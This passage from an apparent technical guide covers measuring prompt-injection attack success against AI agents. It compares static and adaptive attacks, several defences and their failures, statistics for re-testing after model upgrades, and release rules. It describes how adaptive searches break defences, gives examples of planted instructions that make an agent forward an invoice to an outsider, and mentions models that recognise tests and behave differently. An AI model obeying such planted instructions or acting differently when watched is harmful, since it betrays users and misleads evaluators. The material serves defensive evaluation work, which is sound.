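In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 defences, most of which had near-zero ASR in their original papers. The defences included prompts, trained models, detectors, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker, and some of them target jailbreaks. The researchers picked an attack method to suit each defence, from automated search and reinforcement learning to human contestants, and got above 90% ASR against most of the defences.

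Their results on AgentDojo are the most useful for judging a fixed corpus, because they report the benchmark's standard "important instructions" attack beside an automated search. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario, on 80 scenarios from Slack, Travel and Workspace. A selection:

| Model and added defence | Static ASR | ASR under search | Median queries to first success |
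|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, none | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

PIGuard is an injection detector, spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never found a successful attack.

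Of the 32 pairings of model and defence in the full results, 12 had a static ASR of 0%. Under search, their ASRs ranged from 47% to 89%, so the static test gave the same score to systems that differed widely. If the static attack ran on the same 80 scenarios, as the percentages suggest, the rule for zero successes gives undefended GPT-5 Mini an upper limit of 3.7%, yet the search broke 75% of the scenarios. That limit was reasonable for the one template tested, but the search used different texts.

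Some of the gap comes from the number of attempts, since the search had up to 800 and the static attack presumably had one. The results don't show how much higher the static attack's success rate would have been with hundreds of different fixed texts.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with smaller models. For each of seven existing defences, it compares the highest ASR of any static attack with the highest of any of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks across the defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

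The two figures for Qwen3-4B come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 AgentDojo cases. Adaptive attacks take far more resources to run, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases where a static attack had already beaten the undefended model. Part of the 20-point rise therefore comes from testing on more vulnerable cases. Even with no defence, the highest ASR rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. With spotlighting, it rose less, from 45.7% to 52.5%.

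PIGuard's rise, from 5.7% to 50.0%, is harder to explain by the choice of cases. Its 5.7% is 24 successes out of 420. The strongest static attack succeeded against the undefended model in 194 cases. Even if all 24 successes against PIGuard fell among those, its static ASR there would be only 12%. This check is rough because He and colleagues used other static attacks to choose the 40 cases, but it suggests that adaptation caused most of PIGuard's rise.

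The platform PIArena gives a cleaner comparison, since Geng and colleagues ran static and adaptive attacks on the same 13 datasets of text tasks, such as answering questions and summarising. In their adaptive attack, a second language model rewrites the injection according to how the defended system responded. These are the averages for some of the defences, with Qwen3-4B as the main model:

| Defence | Utility without attack | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
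|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |

A static test can rank defences wrongly as well as understate their ASRs. A team choosing from the first three columns would pick PISanitizer, which cleans the text before the model reads it, because it has the lowest static ASR of the four and does not reduce utility. But under the adaptive attack, PISanitizer does far worse than SecAlign++, a trained model. The adaptive attack had more attempts per case, as did the search on AgentDojo, but that was equally true for every defence in the table.

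### What adaptive tests leave open

One objection to these studies is that they give attackers more information and computing power than a real attacker would have. Nasr and colleagues fed detectors' confidence scores back to the search and assumed ample computing power. Dziemian and colleagues call their contest's threat model permissive because participants could see the agent's full conversation. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may never learn which agents read it or what they did next.

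The objection casts some doubt on the exact percentages, but less on the conclusion that the defences can be broken. Attackers can often buy the same product and practise on their own account until something works. They may not need to know much about the defence either. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge of it. Participants in the human contest weren't told which defences they faced, yet at least one of them broke each scenario that Nasr and colleagues compared with the search.

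Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The difficulty also matters to a product team, because a defence that stops everyone who copies a known attack from the internet prevents real harm, even if a specialist can get past it in an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful in this way. Reports of adaptive attacks should therefore state the attacker's access and number of attempts, as *AutoPI* also recommends.

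Adaptive tests don't produce an upper limit either. On the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants, taken together, in all of them. Nine scenarios would have looked safe if Nasr and colleagues had run only the search. Results for one method of defensive training, Meta SecAlign, differ even more. The highest adaptive ASR was 96% in Nasr and colleagues' tests and 25% in those of He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B. The two studies used different models and scenarios, but their attackers also differed. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, while He and colleagues allowed between 80 and 260 for the attacks with a stated query budget.

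The adaptive attacks in He et al. may have been weak. Static attacks had together broken all 40 cases on the undefended model, but the best adaptive attack broke only 57.5%. Their defence, RETA, kept every adaptive attack's success rate below 10%. That is promising, but its worst result on Qwen3-4B, 7.5%, is three successes in 40 cases, from attacks that failed on many cases that static attacks had broken. As Nasr et al. put it, an empirical evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

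Static tests remain better at detecting change. An adaptive attacker writes different attacks for each version of a system, so a change in ASR may come from the attacker's luck. With a fixed set, the team can compare the same cases before and after. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, did this with auto mode's classifier. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, a regression that the improvement in the overall rate would have concealed.

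The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across Apollo's shared and held-out sets. Anthropic rightly warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

### Restrictions outside the model

A limit on *M* has to hold for every possible attack, including ones nobody has written, so no amount of sampling can establish it. A restriction can establish a limit if it works the same way regardless of the input text. For example, if an agent has no tool for sending email, the program's design shows that *M* is zero for any goal that requires sending email.

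*The Same Zero* (2026) compares a restriction of this kind with a defence that depends on the model's behaviour. Both had an ASR of zero on the same 380 static cases, so the rule for zero successes gives both an upper limit of 0.8%. In one system, code outside the model refused high-risk tools unless the platform had recorded an authorisation, which the model couldn't forge. In the other, a prompt told the model to be careful, but it still proposed the malicious tool in 23% of cases. Most of these calls had the details left blank, and the scorer counted only calls that could have worked. A slightly different attack might have led the model to fill in the details. The first system also completed all 20 benign tasks, while the second completed none.

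Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted data, because in most of their scenarios the attack was "guaranteed to fail". They add that such defences suit a limited range of tasks. For example, an agent asked to follow the instructions in a document can't plan every step before reading it.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare restrictions outside the model with the reference monitor, a 1970s design for a component that checks every access in a computer system. Their analysis suggests several assumptions that any claimed limit needs:

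- Every consequential action passes through the check. CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this type, leaks information through side channels that its own developers demonstrated.
- The attacker can't change the rules. Progent, another such system, lets a language model update its rules after reading tool results, so an injection could try to persuade that model to permit a harmful call.
- The system knows which data to trust. If a user pastes in text from a malicious page, the system may treat it as the user's own words. In one system, data with a missing label counts as trusted.
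- The rules actually forbid the harm. An agent with permission to send email can send the wrong file to the wrong person unless the rules also cover recipients and contents.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2% with the standard attack, and was 2.6% with an adaptive attack designed to mislead the model that writes the rules. The adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers, whose company builds tools of this kind, used a single hand-written template for the adaptive attack and say the result doesn't establish that the approach resists strong attackers. Progent's code enforces its rules strictly, so the rules must have allowed the calls behind the 4.2% of standard attacks that succeeded. Utility under attack also fell,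 from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, as when a user asks it to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar. Some systems then ask the user to approve the action, so the limit on what an attacker can do depends on the user's attention, which can be unreliable. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Among those who had already seen 50 or more requests, about 5% refused.

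Controls on actions also do not prevent harm from the agent's answer. A document containing false information may have no instruction to detect and may lead to no forbidden action to block. When Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, the attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and between 44% and 82% of the time with seven of the eight defences they tried. The eighth blocked nearly everything, including every harmless input.

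Auto mode also runs outside the agent's model, but it doesn't provide this kind of limit because it relies on a classifier, which can be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation of the zero result and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. A sandbox without network access would put a real limit on some kinds of harm, as long as the sandbox itself is secure.

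### Wording the claim

The Trajectory Labs result supports three claims:

1. *In July 2026, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205's auto mode in 720 attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios.* The versions belong in the claim because either product can change. OpenAI updated Codex's automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.
2. *If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of a larger set, the ASR on that set is below 4.1%, with 95% confidence.* This allows for attempts at the same scenario going the same way.
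3. *In the same 72 scenarios, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 0.144.5 with automatic review.* This compares two complete products. The 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, so the size of the gap might be quite different on another set.

It doesn't support these:

1. *Attackers will succeed at most 4.1% of the time.* They can use attacks unlike the ones in the test.
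2. *Auto mode stopped the attacks.* Nearly all of them also failed when auto mode was off.
3. *An attacker who keeps trying will fail.* Ten attempts per scenario would usually miss a weakness that works one time in a hundred, and a real attacker can change the text after each failure.

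## Measuring again after a model upgrade

An ASR measured on one model may not hold for the next, and the next usually arrives soon. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) three weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, with Haiku 5.5 released in between. At that pace, re-running the tests has to be routine, with the corpus, harness and decision rule ready before each release.

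### When to run the test again

A new model is the obvious reason for a re-run, but several quieter changes can move ASR just as much.

| Event | Minimum re-run |
|---|---|
| The team moves to a new model snapshot | Old and new snapshots, each with and without the defence |
| An alias moves to a newer release | The same, with both releases under their own fixed names |
| The provider changes a default, such as reasoning effort | The current model with the old value and with the new one |
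| The provider starts routing some requests to another model | The whole corpus, with results split by the model that answered |
| The defence gets a new detector or threshold | The current model with the old and new defence, harmless controls included |
| The provider announces a retirement date | One last, larger run of the old model |

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) gives the identifier for Haiku 5.5 as `claude-haiku-5-5`, which has no date. The team has to check the provider's documentation to find out whether the model behind such a name can change.

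Developers often change the prompt when they upgrade the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* covers differences from Opus 5 in effort, thinking, refusals and the handling of text that users paste into their messages. The handling of pasted text matters for injection because the text may come from an attacker. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* that Anthropic asks developers in the guide to retest their effort settings and to reconsider prompt lines that tell the model to think carefully.

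A team that follows this advice changes the model and the prompt together. It can separate their effects with three runs: the old model with the old prompt, the new model with the old prompt, and the new model with the new prompt. Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of the new model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the new prompt. The release decision depends on the first and third runs, because they test the product users have now and the one that would replace it.

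A small weekly run can serve as an alarm for unannounced changes. Attacks that work about half the time are best for this, because their success rates respond most to a slight shift in behaviour. With 20 such attacks and five attempts at each, the standard error from prediction noise is 5 points, so two weekly results have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then the alarm will go off by chance two or three times a year, so it should serve only to trigger a full run.

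### Claude Opus 5, measured twice

Anthropic published injection results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported results for the same model again in September, beside those for Fable 5.1. Both sets come from Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario. These are the rates without Anthropic's probes:

| Test of Opus 5 | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% (13 of 40 scenarios) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
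| Coding, "without thinking" | 0.41% (8 of 40) | 3.61% (29 of 40) |
| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use, "without thinking" | 0.39% (1 of 14) | 3.57% (4 of 14) |

Two things had changed since July, so using the July column as the baseline for a later model would have given some badly wrong answers.

One was the thinking setting, which Gray Swan discovered had been on in its earlier "without thinking" runs of the Claude 5 models. Its software left the parameter unset, and the API had begun turning thinking on by default for the newest models. In the computer-use test, ASR was about nine times as high after the correction. The error at least partly explains why Opus 5's two July coding rates were so close, because both sets of runs had thinking on. A harness should therefore set every such parameter explicitly, and the team should check a few transcripts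 to confirm that the setting took effect.

The September runs also added fallbacks. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects risky cybersecurity or biology content, it can pass the request to an older model. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that got a valid response. Opus 4.8's ASR in July was 7.03%, so a mixture in those proportions would have an ASR of about 4.2%, more than enough to account for the rise to 2.68%. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, stayed at 0.3% with thinking.

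Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the coding requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the ASR of 9.26% mostly reflects the older model. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but that isn't a fair estimate of its resistance either, because the classifier determined which requests reached it and may have diverted the more dangerous attacks. For customers with the same fallbacks, 9.26% is the relevant figure because they would get the same mixture of models. But a team can't tell what its upgrade did unless it records which model answered each request and reports the rates separately.

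### Comparing the models case by case

The safest way to compare the models is to run the old one again alongside the new one, alternating blocks of cases as in the baseline runs. The team can then check the old model's new results against its stored baseline. If they agree within prediction noise, older results remain usable. If they don't, something in the set-up has changed, and the team should find out what before judging the upgrade.

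After a model upgrade, each test case has to be run from the beginning on the new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a shortcut for estimating how often a model produces disallowed content. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 regenerate only the final reply. It warns that user traffic and its evaluation pipelines drift over time. The method has another problem for injection tests, because the new model might have called different tools earlier in the task and never opened the planted text.

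Suppose a team runs 200 independent cases once on each model, with these invented results:

| | New model resists | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model resists** | 170 | 6 |
| **Old model fails** | 12 | 12 |

The old model failed in 24 cases and the new one in 18, so ASR fell from 12% to 9%. To judge whether that could be chance, McNemar's test ignores the 182 cases where both models did the same. If the models were equally robust, each of the 18 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6:

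*p* = 2 × (C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,6)) / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 = 0.24.

Equally robust models would therefore produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. With 18 changed cases, *p* falls below 0.05 only if the split is 14 to 4 or more uneven. With five or fewer changed cases, *p* stays above 0.05 even if they all change in the same direction.

The team also needs an interval for the size of the change. If *b* cases fail only on the old model and *c* only on the new one, out of *n*, the fall in ASR is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

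SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The standard error here is 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of 7.1 points to a rise of 1.1. Two separate sets of 200 cases with the same rates would have given an interval of about 6 points either side of the estimate, compared with 4.1 here, so pairing the cases narrowed the interval by roughly a third without extra runs.

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per independent case. If the team makes ten attempts at each scenario, it can instead subtract each scenario's old success rate from its new one, then calculate clustered standard errors for the differences with the shortcut used for the baseline. Near-copies of a scenario again count as one group.

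Some of the 18 changed cases probably don't reflect any change in the model. An attack that works 30% of the time on both models will give different results in 42% of single-attempt comparisons (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The team can identify these cases by running every changed case another 20 times on each model. It should judge each case by the new attempts alone, because it chose the cases for their differing first results.

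### A release rule

In the example, someone who wants to ship can point to the three-point fall in ASR, and someone who doesn't can point to six cases that used to be safe. The team should decide how to treat both facts before it has any results. Its rule might look like this:

1. The comparison counts only if the two run records differ in nothing except the model and the time, and at least 98% of attempts have a result.
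2. The upper end of the 95% interval for the change in ASR must be below a rise of 2 points.
3. The interval for the change in benign utility must exclude a loss of more than 3 points.
4. Someone reads both transcripts of every changed case, and the team repeats each newly vulnerable case 20 times on each model.
5. A confirmed new weakness blocks the release if the harm would be irreversible. Any other goes on a list with an owner and a deadline.
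6. The team may describe the new model as more robust only if *p* is below 0.05 in McNemar's test.

The example passes the second item because the interval's upper end is a rise of 1.1 points. It fails the sixth, so the release notes can report that the test found no unacceptable rise in attack success rate, but not that it found an improvement.

A simpler rule, releasing the model unless ASR has risen significantly, would be easier to pass with a smaller test. If the two models swapped places, ASR would rise from 9% to 12% and *p* would still be 0.24, so the model would pass even though the interval extends to a rise of 7.1 points.

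The team should check that an unchanged model could pass its rule. Suppose there are 100 benign tasks, and chance alone makes four succeed only on the old model and four only on the new one. The interval for the change in benign utility then extends 5.5 points either side of zero, so the new model fails the third item even though its utility has not dropped. With 400 tasks and the same share of differing results, the interval narrows to 2.8 points either side of zero and the model narrowly passes.

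Splitting the results by surface or type of harm raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team applies a 5% significance test to each of ten independent categories, an unchanged model has about a 40% chance of showing a significant change in at least one. It is better to name one main comparison for the decision and use the categories to choose which transcripts to read.

Suppose the repeat runs show that four of the six apparent new weaknesses work about equally often on both models. The other two attacks never work on the old model and work at least 15 times out of 20 on the new one. One makes the agent forward an invoice to an outsider, and the other makes it mark a message as read. The invoice attack blocks the release until the team has fixed it, for instance by adding a rule against sending attachments to unknown addresses, and run the test again. The message attack goes on the list.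 The 12 cases that only the old model failed don't compensate for the invoice attack, because an attacker can use whichever attack works.

Transcripts can show why a case is newly vulnerable. The new model may be more likely to obey planted text, or the old model may also have obeyed but failed to complete the attack. Both are weaknesses in the new product, but they need different repairs. The transcripts of apparent improvements need reading too. Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens than Opus 5. If an agent did so by opening fewer files, it would encounter fewer planted instructions, and ASR would fall even if the model were no more resistant. The delivery log would show that fewer instructions had reached the model.

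### Newer models and stronger models

Anthropic's July figures for browser use, without safeguards and with thinking on, include one of the largest improvements on record between successive models:

| Model | Scenarios with a successful attack | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0.93% |

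The totals don't show whether Opus 5 has any new weaknesses. All or none of its 11 failures may be among the 81 scenarios that Opus 4.8 failed. Chance can't explain the improvement in either case, since even with no overlap, the split of 81 to 11 gives a *p* far below one in a million.

When the change is smaller, the strength of the evidence can depend entirely on the unpublished results for each scenario. In the September version of the test, attacks succeeded in 18 of 110 scenarios for Fable 5 and 10 of 110 for Fable 5.1. If the newer model's 10 were all among the older one's 18, the exact test gives *p* = 0.008, which is good evidence of an improvement. If there were no overlap, *p* would be 0.18. Publishing the result for each scenario, without the attack texts, would show how much they overlap and help attackers very little.

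The table also shows that neither capability nor release date is a reliable basis for choosing a model. Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities, but attacks succeeded against it in more than six times as many browser scenarios. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line and released before Opus 5, did best. A newer model can also do worse than an earlier one in the same line. VentureBeat, citing the May system card for Opus 4.8, gives a rate of 5.9% for Mythos Preview in a browser test with 129 environments, about a fifth of the rate for the later Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 has a rate of 31.5% in both cards, which suggests the two sets of results are comparable. According to the May card, Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

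OpenAI's published series contains another apparent regression. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card has one injection result, a robustness score on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. The score, where higher is better, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, ASR rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

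VentureBeat gives no sample size, but a share of pass-or-fail results can round to 0.998 only if there are at least 400 of them. With 400 results each, GPT-5.4 would have had one failure and GPT-5.5 about 15. If the cases were independent and the same for both models, even the least favourable pairing of results would give *p* = 0.0005. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, unless many of the results are repeats of a few attacks.

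The fall looks less severe when compared with an earlier model's score. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's blog post about the system card, puts GPT-5.2 Thinking at 97.1% on what appears to be the same test. GPT-5.5 would then be roughly back at GPT-5.2's level, with GPT-5.4 as the exception. The post criticises the test as too easy to be realistic, given that a model could score 99.8% on it. That seems right, but a new model's lower score on an easy test is still a useful warning, because anybody can copy known attacks.

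Published summaries for newer releases are mostly positive. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test Anthropic reports. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and in agent tests Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting instructions planted by a third party is a different ability from refusing a harmful user, so an injection corpus can't replace a misuse test after an upgrade.

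Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in operating graphical interfaces. This might never affect a text-only agent, but a team whose agent clicks through web forms should weight its corpus towards attacks through graphical interfaces.

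PromptArmor, a security company, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company stands to benefit from that claim. If it is even roughly true, a team moving to Gemini 4 Carbon would measure a 0% attack success rate on most corpora and couldn't use them to tell whether the next release was any better.

ASR may also fall because a model recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such recognition influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

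### What the defence still adds

A model upgrade can make a defence redundant or expose a gap in it, even if the defence hasn't changed. Suppose a filter catches the 60 obvious attacks in a corpus of 100 and misses the 40 subtle ones. Without the filter, 20 obvious attacks and 10 subtle ones succeed against the old model, so the filter cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 30% to 10%. Against the new model, none of the obvious attacks and 8 of the subtle ones succeed. The ASR is now 8% with or without the filter, because the 60 attacks it catches would all fail anyway.

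Something like this may have happened to the first safeguards for Anthropic's browser agent. Anthropic tested four models against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The old safeguards reduced ASR from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4, but only from 8.0% to 7.6% for the more robust Opus 4.5. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the drop for Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance. Improved safeguards cut the rates to 2.0% and 1.4% respectively. A team that had tested the old safeguards only on Sonnet 4 would have expected them to stop over a fifth of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5, but the measured reduction was only about a twentieth.

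Anthropic's September coding results show the same dependence on the model. Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade, and these are the success rates with thinking on, fallbacks included:

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
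| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

Without probes, Sonnet 5 is the most robust of the four models by 37 points. With probes, Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate, though a three-point lead across 40 scenarios could be chance. The probes apparently tend to miss the attacks that still work on Sonnet 5. An estimate that applied Opus 5's 80% reduction to Sonnet 5 would have put its rate at about 4%, a quarter of the measured rate.

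After an upgrade, the team should repeat all four baseline runs on the new model and compare the defence's effect, with its interval, on the old and new models. If the effect has disappeared even on harder attacks, the team may have reason to drop a defence that costs money or blocks harmless text.

Small counts can make a defence look harmful. In the July coding test, the number of scenarios with a successful attack on Mythos 5 rose from 8 of 40 to 11 when probes were added, while successful attempts fell from about 36 in 8,000 (0.45%) to about 33 (0.41%). When a scenario has perhaps one success in 200 attempts, whether it counts as broken depends largely on chance. The exact test can't give a *p* below 0.25 for a change from 8 to 11, whatever the results for individual scenarios were.

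A release rule that allows no increase in successful attacks would also have rejected the probes for Opus 5 in computer use, because of one extra successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

### Backfilling or freezing the test

Sometimes the test has changed since the old model's last run, perhaps because a developer fixed the scorer, and the comparability version has gone up. Inspect Evals describes two ways to restore a fair comparison. Backfilling means running the old model again on the current version of the test. Freezing means installing the old version and running the new model on it.

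Its guide works through both with illustrative scores for valid submissions on MLE-bench. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on the old version and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on the new one, so the 4.6-point gap reflects both the change of model and the change of version. Backfilling gives GPT-4o 92.0% on the new version, which narrows the gap to 3.5 points. Freezing gives GPT-5 94.0% on the old version, which narrows it to 3.1 points. The standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, so none of these gaps would be evidence that GPT-5 is better.

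The guide's rule for recognising noise lets too many chance differences count as real. It advises treating differences within about two standard errors as noise in one place, and within one elsewhere. But the standard error of a difference between two separate scores is about 1.4 times that of either score. Two equally good models would therefore differ by more than two standard errors of a single score 16% of the time, and by more than one 48% of the time. The paired interval avoids this problem if the results for each case are available.

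Backfilling and freezing both cost money, but at different times. Suppose a full set of runs costs $500 per model and the team has results for five older models. Backfilling all five costs $2,500 each time the comparability version goes up, plus $500 for the new model. Freezing costs only the $500 for the new model, but the team has to keep the old software working and accept the faults that the update would have fixed. For an upgrade decision, backfilling only the model in production is usually enough. The team can leave the other four on the old version and label their results accordingly.

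Freezing the harness makes sense when the decision is urgent and the old version's faults are minor. It is a poor choice if the old scorer was inaccurate, because the new model's scores would be inaccurate too, perhaps by a different amount. An old harness may also be unable to run the new model properly. For example, Anthropic's API doesn't allow developers to turn thinking off for Fable 5.1, so a team whose baseline has thinking off can't reproduce that setting. The team can only compare the old product with the new one and record that both the model and the thinking setting changed.

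In September, Anthropic backfilled results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and reported them beside those for Fable 5.1. Readers can compare the models within that table, but comparisons across system cards can be badly misleading. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 browser scenarios in July, and against Fable 5 in 18 of 110 in September. If the 110 are what was left after Anthropic dropped 19 scenarios, attacks had succeeded against Mythos 5 in at least 52 of them, so the smaller set can't explain the difference. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 are also an unlikely explanation, because that model had done slightly worse than Mythos 5 in July. Anyone who mistook the two figures for results before and after a model upgrade would credit the model with an improvement that must have had another cause.

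### When the old model is gone

A team can no longer backfill results once the provider retires the old model. If the team knows the retirement date, it can do a final run beforehand with more attempts per scenario than usual, covering all four conditions and including cases it expects to add to the corpus soon. It should keep the complete transcripts.

If the scorer has changed, the team can still rescore the old model's saved transcripts. If a change affected only some cases, the team can compare the models on the rest, as long as the case IDs have stayed the same. Neither method helps if the agent loop or the system prompt has changed, because the old model might have acted differently under the new version.

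A third model that ran on both versions of the test can serve as a bridge, but a weak one, because the comparison assumes that the change of version affected the bridge model and the retired model equally. Suppose the retired model had an ASR of 12% on the old version, the bridge model had 20% on the old version and 26% on the new one, and the new model has 15% on the new version. Adding the bridge model's six-point increase to the retired model's 12% gives an adjusted ASR of 18%, which makes the new model look better at 15%. However, the move from the original AgentDojo to the Inspect port lowered GPT-4o's ASR by 16 points and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by one, so even the direction of such an adjustment can be wrong.

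A bridge is more useful for showing whether the harness has changed. An open-weight model suits this role because the team can store the weights, pin the serving software and run the model for as long as it likes. If that model's ASR jumps between two runs that should be identical, the cause lies in the test. If nothing connects the old results to the new ones, the team should start a new baseline and break the chart's line between them.

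## Replacing the corpus without losing the comparison

A corpus's results gradually lose their meaning even if nobody edits it. This happens for four main reasons, which don't all change ASR in the same direction.

Saturation happens when scores reach the end of the scale. Once every model resists nearly every attack, further improvements barely change the scores, and models that differ a lot get almost the same score. Saturation can also happen at the top of the attack-success scale, as in the early ten-attempt results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART).

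Leakage means that the attacks, or close variants, have entered a model's training data. ASR then falls further on this corpus than on other attacks, which makes the new model look more robust than it is. Leakage can happen by accident. Anthropic disclosed in a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of reasoning puzzles, after first reporting that it had used only the public training set. The correction also replaced a chart of public test set scores with scores on a semi-private set that wasn't in the training data. Companies may also train on the attacks deliberately. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models to support work on robustness. Training on those attacks is a sensible way to protect customers, but a later model's score on them partly measures how well it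 learned them.

An attack tuned to one model may also fail on its successor even if the successor's training data contained nothing like it. The resulting fall in ASR is real for the old attacks, but it overstates the improvement against attacks written for the new model.

Finally, a model may recognise the test and behave differently, which can move ASR either way. It may check everything more carefully, or it may conclude that nothing is at stake and carry out an instruction it would otherwise have ignored.

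Leakage and ageing are the most awkward for upgrade tests, because they lower ASR just as a real improvement would.

### The rise and retirement of ART

ART was retired about eight months after it produced a headline result. It has 19 scenarios for agents that call tools, and it measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts. For Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. Competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

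In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic put Opus 4.5's rate within 100 attempts at 16.5%. The model hadn't changed, but Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and the new figure covers only indirect injections. The Opus 4.5 card had one chart for indirect injections and another that added direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures come from. It would therefore be wrong to compare the 63% figure with any later result.

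These are the later rates within 100 attempts, from the cards for Opus 4.6 and, in the last three rows, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8:

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 14.4% |

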